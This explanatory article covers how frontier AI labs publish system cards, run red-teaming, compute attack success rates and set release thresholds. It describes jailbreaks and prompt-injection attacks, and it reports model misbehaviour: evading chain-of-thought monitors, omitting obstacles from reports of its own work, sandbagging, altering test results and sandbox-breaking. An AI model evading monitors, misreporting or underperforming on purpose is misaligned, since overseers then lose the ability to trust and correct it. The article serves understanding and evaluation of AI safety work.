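# Self-regulation by frontier AI labs: red-teaming, safety evaluations and the limits of published system cards

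## What do frontier AI labs publish about the safety of their models?

A frontier AI lab is a company that develops some of the most capable AI models of its time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Their main products are large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text, and increasingly from practice at tasks, to answer questions, write software and operate a computer for a user. The same abilities could help a criminal break into a network or, in the worst case that the labs plan for, help someone make a biological weapon. A model can also take harmful actions that nobody requested.

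Under self-regulation, an industry writes its own rules and checks its own compliance. A frontier AI lab chooses which dangers to test for, runs most of the tests, judges the results, decides whether to release the model and writes the public account of what it did. Outsiders take part at several points, mostly at the lab's invitation. Laws now also require some of this documentation. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report with each new frontier model. The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to document their risk assessments, mainly for regulators.

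### From training to release

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, went through the usual stages, but with more interruptions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the long safety document released with the model, gives only an outline of the training. The model learned first from filtered datasets and then through reinforcement learning, a method that rewards good results. The reinforcement learning taught it to write out its reasoning, called a "chain of thought", before it answers. The lab alone decides what data to use and when to stop training, and labs usually publish little about a model at this stage.

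During the summer, two OpenAI models other than GPT-6 Astra were involved in a security breach at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while they were being tested. OpenAI paused some development for two weeks and tightened its controls on training and testing, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. It tightened them again after concluding that Astra might reach "Critical", the top level of cyberattack ability in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy defining dangerous levels of ability. Staff encrypted the checkpoints (saved copies of the model), restricted access to them and paused any work that did not meet the new rules.

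Labs use new models internally, often well before the public can, which is called internal deployment. For Astra, OpenAI introduced "blocking" alignment tests, which checked whether the model did what its developers intended and stayed within the limits they set. Astra had to pass before staff could use it, and OpenAI restricted its use for a period before giving wider access to it as a coding agent. A monitoring system tracked everything the model did with tools, including its chain of thought, and alerted people who could stop the job. OpenAI made these decisions itself and described the controls in the system card after internal use had begun. Internal deployment is routine. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's launch announcement for a later pair of models, reports that many of the company's employees use Sol as their default.

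Labs test their models while using them internally. In red-teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make a model or its safeguards fail. Safeguards are measures that limit misuse or unauthorised action, such as trained refusals, automatic filters, monitoring and restricted access. An input that defeats them is called a jailbreak. A dangerous-capability evaluation instead tests whether a model could give serious help with a specified harm. OpenAI ran both kinds of test on Astra. It also worked with an external evaluator, the security company Gray Swan, on prompt injection. In this kind of attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or an email, hoping that an AI agent will obey them.

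OpenAI published some test results for Astra before it released the model. In a post on its path to release, it reported that Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Staff worried that Astra had seen the answers in training, so they built a new version of the test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Astra did far better on this version than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test.

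A company's leadership decides whether to release a model. Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate then decides, and a board committee can review the decision. The outcome is rarely a plain yes or no. For example, some cybersecurity customers got Astra first, other paying customers were to follow, and free users got no access. Governments can also influence the decision. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), dated 26 June, says the company would start with a small group of trusted partners because the US government had asked it to. OpenAI published the full card on 9 July.

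OpenAI published the Astra card on 3 September, the day the rollout began, alongside a short safety overview. On 9 September it reworked the card's alignment section and added a caution that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. On 22 September it corrected scores on a health benchmark after finding that it had misconfigured the test. A week later it added an appendix on a new line of always-on agents that run on Astra. Anthropic also edits its published cards. In June 2026 it changed the alignment risk in the summary of the card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 from "low" to "very low", to match the body of the document (Anthropic, 2026). Anyone who quotes a system card therefore needs to give the date of the version.

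### The model card

These documents developed from the much shorter model card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu et al., 2018) proposed that developers attach a record of one or two pages to every machine-learning model they release. Eight of its nine authors worked at Google. The paper argued that people chose and used models without any way of knowing where those models failed. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, had found that commercial face-recognition systems did not detect her face, and she and others later showed that such systems made disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women. Such errors had been discovered only after the systems were in use.

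The proposed card has nine sections:

- **Model details**: who built the model, when, which version it is, and where to send questions.
- **Intended use**: the uses and users the developers had in mind, and the uses they consider out of scope.
- **Factors**: the groups of people, instruments and conditions across which performance might vary.
- **Metrics**: how the developers measured performance, and why they chose those measures.
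- **Evaluation data**: the datasets behind the reported results.
- **Training data**: the same for the data the model learned from, where the developer can provide it.
- **Quantitative analyses**: results for each group separately, and for combinations such as age with sex.
- **Ethical considerations**.
- **Caveats and recommendations**.

Model cards were meant to help software developers check whether a model suited a product, buyers compare models, and people harmed by a model seek a remedy. The two worked examples were for models with a single narrow job, one detecting smiling faces and the other detecting toxic comments.

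Mitchell and colleagues also allowed companies to withhold some information. They did not want the section on model details to force anyone to reveal proprietary training techniques, and they accepted that details of the training data might be impossible to provide in practice. Frontier labs make full use of this allowance. OpenAI says little more about Astra's training data than that the datasets were diverse and that it filtered them, partly to reduce personal information.

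### How the system card grew out of it

A one-page card suits a narrow model such as a smile detector, but a general-purpose language model has too many intended uses to list in a paragraph, and much of its safety depends on the system around it. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) traces the system card to Meta, which argued that risk arises in the whole chain of data, model and product, so a description of the model alone is not enough. The paper counts 22 Meta system cards, which explain to ordinary users how Facebook and Instagram rank what they see.

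Frontier labs use the name "card" for a different kind of document. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, published in March 2023, was mainly an account of the dangers that the company and outside experts had found before the launch and what OpenAI had done about them. System cards still follow that pattern. OpenAI introduces its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) as a detailed report of its work to understand and reduce the model's risks. Mitchell's card describes a product for its users, whereas a system card also describes the developer's own conduct, and so it also serves as the developer's case for having released the model.

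The word "system" matters because a product's safety depends on its safeguards as well as its model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one underlying model in two forms. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Readers could not judge how safe either product is from a card that covered only the underlying model. Similarly, OpenAI notes in the Astra card that its jailbreak tests measure only one layer of the defences, because it ran them without the filters that protect the public product.

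Anthropic's system cards have also become very long. The card for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had 150 pages according to *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (dave.engineer, 2025). *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (ypyl, 2026) gives 212 for its successor in February 2026, and AllThings.How's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* (2026) gives 232 for the next one, in April. OpenAI's cards can be far shorter. The last section of its GPT-5.2 card, from December 2025, starts on page 25 according to the contents page. Page counts are a poor guide to how much testing a lab did, because part of the length of Anthropic's cards comes from material that has little to do with danger, such as general performance benchmarks and an assessment of the model's own welfare.

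The labs share no common format for these documents, and even the names vary. Google publishes "model cards", and Microsoft publishes "transparency notes" for its Copilot products. Anthropic corrected a stray "model card" to "system card" in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page, which lists its recent cards, includes a "model card" for an image classifier for child sexual abuse material and a "system card" for GPT-6 Cyber.

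### Four kinds of document

A system card makes sense only beside the other documents that a lab publishes.

| Document | Purpose | Example | How often it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | To report the tests and safeguards for a particular release | OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra | A new one with each major model, with corrections and addenda afterwards |
| Safety framework | To define dangerous capabilities and commit the lab to a response | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework; Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Whenever the lab revises it, sometimes around a release |
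| Risk report | To argue how large the overall risk from the lab's models is | Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 | From time to time, on its own schedule |
| Behaviour specification | To set out how a model should act, including what it should refuse | OpenAI's Model Spec | Whenever the lab changes its aims for the model's conduct |

The four documents depend on one another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model can help with known types of chemical and biological weapon but not with novel ones. Readers need Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy to interpret that finding, because it defines the two levels. The card also states in one line that the risk of catastrophic harm from the model acting against its developers' intentions is low, and it refers to the August Risk Report for the reasoning. That report came out weeks before the model, so the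 argument for Opus 5.5 rests partly on the judgement that the new model is similar enough to the older ones for the report's reasoning to apply.

The lab also controls the wording of all four. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) noticed that version 3.3 of Anthropic's policy had changed the test for novel biological and chemical weapons from whether a model could significantly help an attacker to whether it could stand in for scarce, world-class human experts. He considers the new test strictly harder to meet. Anthropic called the change a revision in the policy and a clarification in the system card. Mowshowitz is a severe critic of the labs, but his complaint about the word "clarification" is easy to accept if the new test is harder to meet.

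Labs also publish other material alongside these documents. A launch post, such as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), presents the model to customers, highlights some safety results and refers readers to the system card for the rest. In May 2025, OpenAI opened a web page of ongoing test results. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* quotes the company's explanation that system cards describe safety at launch, while the page would let it share later measurements.

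### Inside one card

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026 (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026). Mowshowitz, again writing as thezvi, went through the model's system card section by section.

Section 1, a safety overview, includes some unfavourable results. OpenAI reports that the new model showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of evaluation awareness, or recognising that it is being tested. In some experiments it was better at evading the monitors that read its chain of thought. It was also more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. Its resistance to jailbreaks fell during development, so OpenAI adjusted its refusals. Section 1.2 covers use inside the company.

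Section 2, the Preparedness Assessment, holds the verdicts that matter most for release. OpenAI placed the model at Critical for cybersecurity and at High, one level down, for biological and chemical threats. It also placed it at High for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of further AI, which no model that OpenAI had released outside the company had reached before. The evidence follows by type of danger:

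- **Biology (2.1.1).** OpenAI's own tests showed a slight decline from GPT-6 Astra on tasks for the High level and a small net gain on tasks for the Critical level. Of the outside evaluators, Sequitur Research found large improvements and SecureBio a mixture of gains and losses.
- **Cybersecurity (2.1.2).** The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, placed the model at the frontier. The security firm Irregular found no improvement on GPT-6 Astra.
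- **AI self-improvement (2.1.3).** OpenAI used five tests. In one the model receives code and logs from failed OpenAI experiments and has to find the cause. In another it has to cut the time needed to train a small language model.

The published results disagree on whether GPT-6.2 Astra is better at biology than its predecessor. Publishing the disagreement is still useful, since OpenAI's own tests alone would have suggested that little had changed.

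Section 2.2 covers safeguards. OpenAI restricts the version that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests to a small group of separately approved customers. It also examines how a model that does AI research could cause harm. For instance, the model might alter test results that the company later relies on, in work that looks ordinary enough to pass human review.

OpenAI and Anthropic chose to order their topics differently. OpenAI's September card for GPT-6 Astra covers training data, internal use, everyday safety (self-harm, violence, users under 18) and resistance to attack in sections 2 to 5. Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5.5 starts with the tests under its Responsible Scaling Policy, followed by cybersecurity, conversations on topics such as child safety, mental health and elections, and then the model's behaviour as an agent. In the part on agents, Anthropic reports that, without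 the extra safeguards of the public product, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models Anthropic tested.

Scores from different cards, or from different parts of one card, are rarely comparable. OpenAI warns in the Astra card that readers should generally not compare its scores with those in earlier cards, because the policies, datasets and grading methods keep changing. Safety and capability scores in the same document can also come from different reasoning settings. In its August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI explained that it runs safety tests at the lowest setting, which covers most everyday use, and capability tests at the highest, to find the model's upper limit.

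## How does red-teaming work, and what can it show?

In the 1960s, the US military used the term "red team" for people who modelled how the Soviet Union would behave. Computer security specialists later borrowed it for studying a system as an attacker would, as Feffer, Sinha and colleagues recount in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024). AI labs now use it for a much wider range of tests. One successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but it is far harder to show that no serious weakness remains, and much of the argument about red-teaming is about how close a lab can come to showing this.

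### How a campaign runs

A red-teaming campaign starts with choosing a threat to test. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) suggests asking what the harm is, who would cause it and who would suffer it. For example, testers might ask whether a person with no laboratory training could get useful help from the model with a known virus. Lab staff usually choose the first topics because they have seen early test results and know where the new model is likely to be stronger. Outside testers can then add topics that the staff missed.

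The lab then recruits testers whose expertise fits the threat. For GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act on its own. For the image generator DALL-E 3, it gave more weight to disinformation and bias. The work is hard on testers, who may spend days thinking like criminals and reading what the model produces. It can also give them an advantage, since they see a model before their competitors in research or business do.

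Red-teaming results depend as much on the testers' access to the model as on their expertise. Testing a model without safeguards shows what an attacker could get if every defence failed, but ordinary users will never use that version. Testing the finished product shows what users could actually obtain, though the product may already be public by then. Testers with a programming interface can send thousands of prompts automatically, while those with the ordinary chat window see what a customer sees.

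Time limits also affect what testers find. Feffer and colleagues noticed that some testers with little time kept attacking the same topic because it easily produced harmful answers, so harder topics may have gone untested. Experts generally had more time and fewer restrictions, and explored their chosen risks in more detail.

Testers record each prompt and response, the type of harm, a severity rating and their reasons for the rating. Someone at the lab then has to decide whether the response broke a rule, and sometimes there is no rule yet. Testers of GPT-4o's speech feature found that the model occasionally imitated the user's voice when answering. OpenAI decided that the model should use only its preset voices, and built a test to detect when it used any other.

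People can't read hundreds of thousands of responses, so labs also use AI models as graders. In November 2026, Anthropic warned that these graders can overlook harmful information, favour longer answers and prefer models from their own developer, Business Standard reported. A grader might pass a response because it includes a warning, even if dangerous instructions follow. Anthropic also recommended grading whole conversations and failing the model if any reply is inappropriate, because a model may refuse a request at first and comply after several follow-up questions.

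Finally, the lab fixes what it can, for example by training the model further, improving a filter or changing a product setting. Engineers then repeat the old attacks (regression testing) and try variations, since a fix may block only the tester's exact wording. Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI turned testers' findings on DALL-E 3 into a test it could run on later versions without hiring the testers again. GPT-4 wrote many new prompts modelled on the testers' prompts, and a GPT-4 classifier checked whether the system refused or safely rewrote them.

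### Experts, machines, contests and bounties

Experts are best at judging whether an answer would help someone do harm. A biologist, for example, can tell a plausible but useless protocol from a working one. As models improve, fewer people know enough to judge their answers, and those people are expensive to hire.

Automated red-teaming is much cheaper per attempt. One model writes an attack, then repeatedly revises it based on the responses. OpenAI calls its own automated attacker GPT-Red and uses it both to train models and to test them. Outsiders can also run automated attacks on a large scale. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* covers 7,826 harmful requests and hundreds of thousands of attempts. The method's weakness is that it depends on how the attacking and grading models were trained. Feffer and colleagues point out that developers trained some early graders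 on existing collections of offensive dialogue, so those graders detected only certain kinds of offence.

Open competitions bring in people a lab would not have thought to recruit. In one, attendees at the DEF CON hacker conference attacked models from several companies. The security company Gray Swan runs online arenas and collects the best attacks into a benchmark.

A bug bounty pays outsiders for the faults they report. In April 2026, OpenAI offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5's biology safeguards, meaning one that works on many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each. To win, a single prompt had to get the model to answer all five questions in OpenAI's biology challenge, from a fresh chat and without triggering moderation, according to Developments Today's *A bug bounty aimed at biology risk*. Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026) adds that testing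 ran from 28 April to 27 July and that partial successes could earn smaller awards.

The terms made success easy to verify, but they were narrow. Only approved applicants could take part, and only the Codex desktop app was in scope. The top prize did not encourage attacks through ChatGPT's website or attacks that needed a different prompt for each question. If nobody had claimed the prize, that would have been evidence about only one kind of attack on one product.

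### Attacking the model or attacking its safeguards

A lab can attack the model alone or the whole product, where a harmful request also has to get past separate filters. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) describes how Claude Fable 5's classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry passed flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said that more than 1,000 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak of Fable 5.

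After Fable 5 launched, a researcher claimed to have broken it. Anthropic replied that overcoming the model's refusals does not switch off the separate safeguards, SecurityWeek reported. It also said that Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. The distinction between refusals and safeguards is fair, but Anthropic was judging a claim against its own product, partly from usage records that outsiders cannot inspect.

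Safeguards can also fail by blocking harmless work. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%. Labs have a commercial reason to reduce these false alarms. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing and said the safeguards were equally robust. Checking that claim would require running the same attacks on both versions, because the drop in blocks alone doesn't show how well the safeguards stop attacks.

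### What an attack success rate means

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed. If 5 attempts in 1,000 succeed, the rate is 0.5%.

That sounds low, but an attacker can keep trying. Each attempt fails with probability 0.995, so if the attempts are independent, the chance that all 200 fail is 0.995 multiplied by itself 200 times, or about 37%. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

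1 − (1 − 0.005)^200 ≈ 63%

An attack success rate means little without the number of attempts. If a system blocks 99.5% of attacks, an attacker who makes enough attempts could still get through on most days.

A test in which every attack fails also leaves uncertainty about the true success rate. Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. If the true success rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no successes would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. So at 95% confidence, the testers can rule out only rates above roughly 1%. As a rule of thumb, when no attempt succeeds, this upper limit is 3 divided by the number of attempts. To lower it to 0.01%, the testers would need about 30,000 attempts without a success.

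Both calculations assume that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, which is often untrue of real attempts. Suppose a model always complies with some requests, one in every 200, and always refuses the rest. The average success rate is still 0.5%, but repeating a refused request 200 times would achieve nothing, so the 63% figure would be far too high. The figure may be too low for an attacker who learns from each refusal, because nearly every attempt might succeed once the attacker finds a universal jailbreak. On a live product, the lab may also ban the account long before the 200th attempt.

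The 300 attempts in the clean run also need to resemble the attacks that criminals will use. If the testers all know the same tricks, their attempts contain much less information than the formula assumes. A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

Gray Swan tested Astra against prompt injection using 1,810 attacks from its arenas. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt were independent and every scenario equally hard, the single-attempt rate would be about 0.6% for Astra and 2.1% for Sol. But if attacks on Astra always succeeded in 8.5% of scenarios and never in the rest, its single-attempt rate would also be 8.5%. Gray Swan therefore plots the results for 1, 10 and 15 attempts.

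### What OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's system card for Astra contains several kinds of red-teaming, with very different amounts of detail.

| Test | Target | Effort reported | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of cybersecurity jailbreaks | Model alone | Prompts from attacker models, half of them from an attacker that OpenAI kept out of training | Astra refused 91.5%; GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59.0% |
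| Gray Swan's prompt injections | Version with safeguards on | 1,810 attacks, up to 15 attempts per scenario | 8.5% success against Astra; 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol |
| OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks | Model with safeguards | About 200,000 GPU-hours for one part of the work | New jailbreaks found, after which OpenAI added defences |
| Four private red-teaming firms | Model with safeguards | No number of testers, hours or attempts | No jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria |

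OpenAI also used the comparison between 91.5% and 59% in its post on the path to Astra's release. It needs care because, according to the card, attacker models wrote those prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so the older model was bound to do badly. The comparison shows that Astra resists attacks that worked on its predecessors. In OpenAI's harder test, attackers adapt over several turns, and Astra passes only if it withstands every attempt the attacker is allowed. Astra also did better than earlier models on this test.

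The automated search used 200,000 GPU-hours, or about 23 years of work for a single chip, excluding the computing used by the attacking models. Because this figure measures computing time rather than attempts, nobody outside OpenAI can use it to calculate a success rate.

The four private firms' testing looks like the most independent evidence, but OpenAI gives the least detail about it. The firms combined human testers with automated methods and could see which layer of the defences had blocked an attack. OpenAI counted a jailbreak only if it unlocked behaviour that company policy forbids and left the model capable enough to be useful, and it reports that none met both criteria. It doesn't give the number of attempts, so a reader can't tell whether that result is comparable to 300 trials without a jailbreak or 30,000. It also doesn't list the attacks that fell short of its criteria. In 2025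 OpenAI gave more detail about its tests of the biology safeguards for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, reporting more than 5,000 hours of testing across three campaigns.

OpenAI's own search did find new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop cyberattacks. Its attackers could read Astra's chain of thought and the internal safeguard policies. This access probably explains part of the difference in results, though the two efforts may also have used different standards for what counted as a find.

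### "Security theater" and the reply to it

In January 2024, when governments had begun to rely on red-teaming, Feffer and colleagues criticised it as security theatre, a measure that reassures people without protecting them much. President Biden's executive order on AI, which his successor later revoked, mentioned red-teaming eight times. It defined the practice as structured testing to find flaws, but did not specify which flaws to look for, who should look for them or what should happen afterwards.

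The study covered six public cases: Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the DEF CON event. The organisers had different goals and gave testers different resources. In half of the cases, they published no examples of the harmful behaviour they had found. Anthropic released all 38,961 attacks from one case, but withheld its national security findings from another as too sensitive. There was no common standard for reporting or test of success, so a company could say that it had red-teamed a model without committing itself to much.

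The researchers saw some use in red-teaming but objected to treating it as an answer to every worry about safety. They proposed a list of questions for organisers, such as what level of risk is acceptable, whether anyone could reproduce the exercise and who must fix the faults. Their evidence is now old, and current system cards contain far more detail than most of those six cases did. But the missing numbers for the four private firms are the kind of gap the researchers complained about.

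Labs can reply that red-teaming finds real faults, which they then fix. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives the best examples. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Its experts first thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but they then combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent. The full attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

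The UK's AI Security Institute began working with OpenAI on the company's biology safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI gave the institute prototypes, versions of the model with some guardrails removed, and access to its safety monitor's reasoning. It also switched off account bans. The institute attacked the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute attacked again, producing more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off so many moderation flags that an ordinary attacker would probably have been banned first. The institute has since tested GPT-5.5's safeguards as well.

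These cases are good evidence that red-teaming is not only for show. OpenAI wrote the account, but the faults were specific and the testers worked for governments. The cases are a weaker answer to the complaint about standards, because finding and fixing a fault gives little idea of how many others the testers missed or when a lab has tested enough. Ahmad and colleagues concede part of this when they call for thresholds set by outsiders and for ways to hold developers accountable for the risks that testers find.

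Official and industry bodies have published more guidance since the "security theater" criticism appeared in January 2024. Japan's AI Safety Institute issued a guide to red-teaming methods in September 2024, and *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) cites others from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. The labs' practices have also grown more alike in some respects, with OpenAI and Anthropic both treating the universal jailbreak as a central target and using bug bounties.

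The labs' measurements remain hard to compare. VentureBeat compared Anthropic's claim to prevent 96% of prompt injections in tool use with a finding by the technology company Fujitsu that about 20% of its injection attacks worked on GPT-5, and noted that the metrics and attack methods differed. OpenAI and Anthropic also have their own criteria for a serious jailbreak, so an attack that counts as serious at one company might not at the other. OpenAI considers whether the model is still capable enough to be useful after the attack. Anthropic has its own jailbreak framework for Fable, and its system card for Fable 5.1 reports no evidence of a jailbreak of "critical severity".

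## How do labs decide whether a model is too dangerous to release?

Labs first decide how dangerous a model is, using dangerous-capability evaluations to test what it could do without safeguards. They then decide whether their safeguards are good enough for a model of that kind, using red-teaming to test whether the safeguards hold. Labs rarely declare a model too dangerous to release. OpenAI, for example, has released several models that it places at the top of its own scale for cyberattacks.

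### From a scenario to a decision

The process begins with a threat scenario. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, which means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks a danger closely if it meets five conditions. There must be a plausible route from the AI to the harm and a way to measure the relevant ability. The harm must be severe, it must be either immediate or impossible to undo, and it must be something nobody could have caused at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021. Three dangers met all five conditions: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI put nuclear and radiological threats on a second list for further study.

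In one biological scenario, a person with basic technical training but no expertise uses a model to make a known pathogen. The lab uses this scenario to set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which it requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI sets its threshold at "meaningful counterfactual assistance", meaning help that makes a real difference compared with what the novice could have done with tools available in 2021.

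Nobody can directly test whether a model would help novices make weapons, because the test would require novices to try to make them. Staff instead use proxy tests, which are safer or simpler tasks that stand in for the dangerous one. For example, they might ask the model to find the mistake in a laboratory protocol.

The staff then have to draw out the model's best performance, a step called elicitation. They may give it tools, let it think for longer or remove its refusals, which can hide much of what it can do. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* reports that the general-access version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of a set of sensitive security requests, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built from the same model for security work, completed 95%. A lab that tested only the general version would learn how often it refuses but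 very little about its skill.

Staff then compare the results with the wording of the threshold, where words like "meaningful" are open to wide interpretation. If they decide that the model has reached the threshold, they choose and test safeguards and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Someone senior then approves or refuses the release.

OpenAI now repeats this at several points. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI published the day after GPT-6.2 Astra's launch, describes three stages: research, use by OpenAI's own employees, and release. A model needs a safety review to move to the next stage. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, which leaves open how many the group sees.

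### The thresholds

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, compared the labs' policies in 2025. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features they share, including efforts to elicit a model's full capabilities, a timetable for testing and conditions for halting development. Their thresholds differ more. The table gives OpenAI's thresholds from April 2025 and Google DeepMind's from the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in late February 2026, so its entries for cybersecurity, AI research and who decides show the rules that applied to Claude Opus 4.6 earlier that month.

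| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | **High:** real help for a novice in making a known threat. **Critical:** enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or completes the whole process itself with laboratory equipment | **CB-1:** significant help with known weapons. **CB-2:** the same for novel weapons, which since version 3.3 means standing in for scarce, world-class experts | Enough help to attackers with low or medium resources to add to expected harm on a severe scale |
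| Cybersecurity | **High:** automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws. **Critical:** does this with unknown flaws in many hardened systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general instruction | No formal threshold | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add to expected harm on a severe scale |
| AI research | **High:** worth as much as a strong mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher, compared with 2024. **Critical:** fully automated AI research | Could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | Speeds up AI progress well beyond historical rates, or could replace any Google team working on better AI at similar cost |
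| Final decision | Company leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation; a board committee oversees it | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | A corporate governance body |

At all three companies, people inside the company make the final decision. Unlike most of the others, Google DeepMind's thresholds are based on expected harm, which depends partly on how many attackers there are and what they would do with the model. Tests of the model's skill therefore provide only part of the information needed to tell whether it has crossed a threshold.

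OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model rated High. At Critical, it also requires them during development, and in April 2025 it promised to "halt further development" until it had specified what safeguards of a Critical standard would be. (Anthropic weakened its own pledge to pause in February 2026.) OpenAI's specific guidance for a High rating in AI self-improvement calls only for strong security controls, whereas High ratings in biology and cybersecurity also call for protections against misuse.

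In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate governance document for regulators in California and the EU, and said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation for managing the most serious risks. The ratings in the November system card for GPT-6.2 use the same two levels.

### Why a low score tells a lab more than a high one

Labs use some proxy tests as rule-out evaluations, which can show that a model lacks a dangerous ability but not that it has one. Suppose that anyone able to make a dangerous virus could also spot the errors in a laboratory protocol. A model that can't spot the errors then can't guide someone through making the virus, but a model that can spot them may still fail at everything else the work requires.

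Some invented numbers show how lopsided the evidence is. Say that staff think there is a 10% chance that a new model is over the threshold. A model over the threshold would pass the test 95% of the time. A model below it would still pass 60% of the time, because the test is easier than the real task. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the model is over the threshold becomes:

- after a fail: (0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.40) ≈ 1.4%
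- after a pass: (0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.60) ≈ 15%

A model's estimated risk falls to about a seventh of its earlier value if the model fails the test and rises by half if it passes. But a model that passes is still probably below the threshold.

A fail provides no reassurance if the elicitation is poor. If staff use clumsy prompts, for example, even a model over the threshold might fail 40% of the time, as often as a model under it. A fail would then leave the estimated chance that the model is over the threshold at 10%. Deliberate underperformance by the model, which researchers call sandbagging, would have the same effect.

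OpenAI used a rule-out argument for GPT-5.6 in July 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol could find software flaws and write pieces of an attack, but in testing it could not carry out a complete attack on a hardened target by itself, so OpenAI concluded that the model was below Critical. That inference is sound if the tests drew out the model's full abilities. OpenAI plots results at different levels of reasoning effort, which gives readers some idea of whether more thinking time would have changed the conclusion.

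### What happens when a model passes every test

Once a model passes all the rule-out tests, its developer can no longer use them to show that the model is safe, but the results are only weak evidence that it is dangerous. The labs have dealt with this in several ways.

One option for a lab that cannot rule out a dangerous capability is to assume the model has it. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* explains that in August 2025 the company treated the model's reasoning version as High in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. It had done the same for ChatGPT Agent. This is a sensible response, and a fairly easy one at the High level, where the lab can add safeguards and still release the model. It is harder at the Critical level, where OpenAI had promised to halt development.

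Labs can also respond by testing the dangerous ability itself. This is possible in cybersecurity, where staff can let a model attack real software on their own machines. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its next model, GPT-6 Astra. The tests and expert assessments available at that point were inconclusive.

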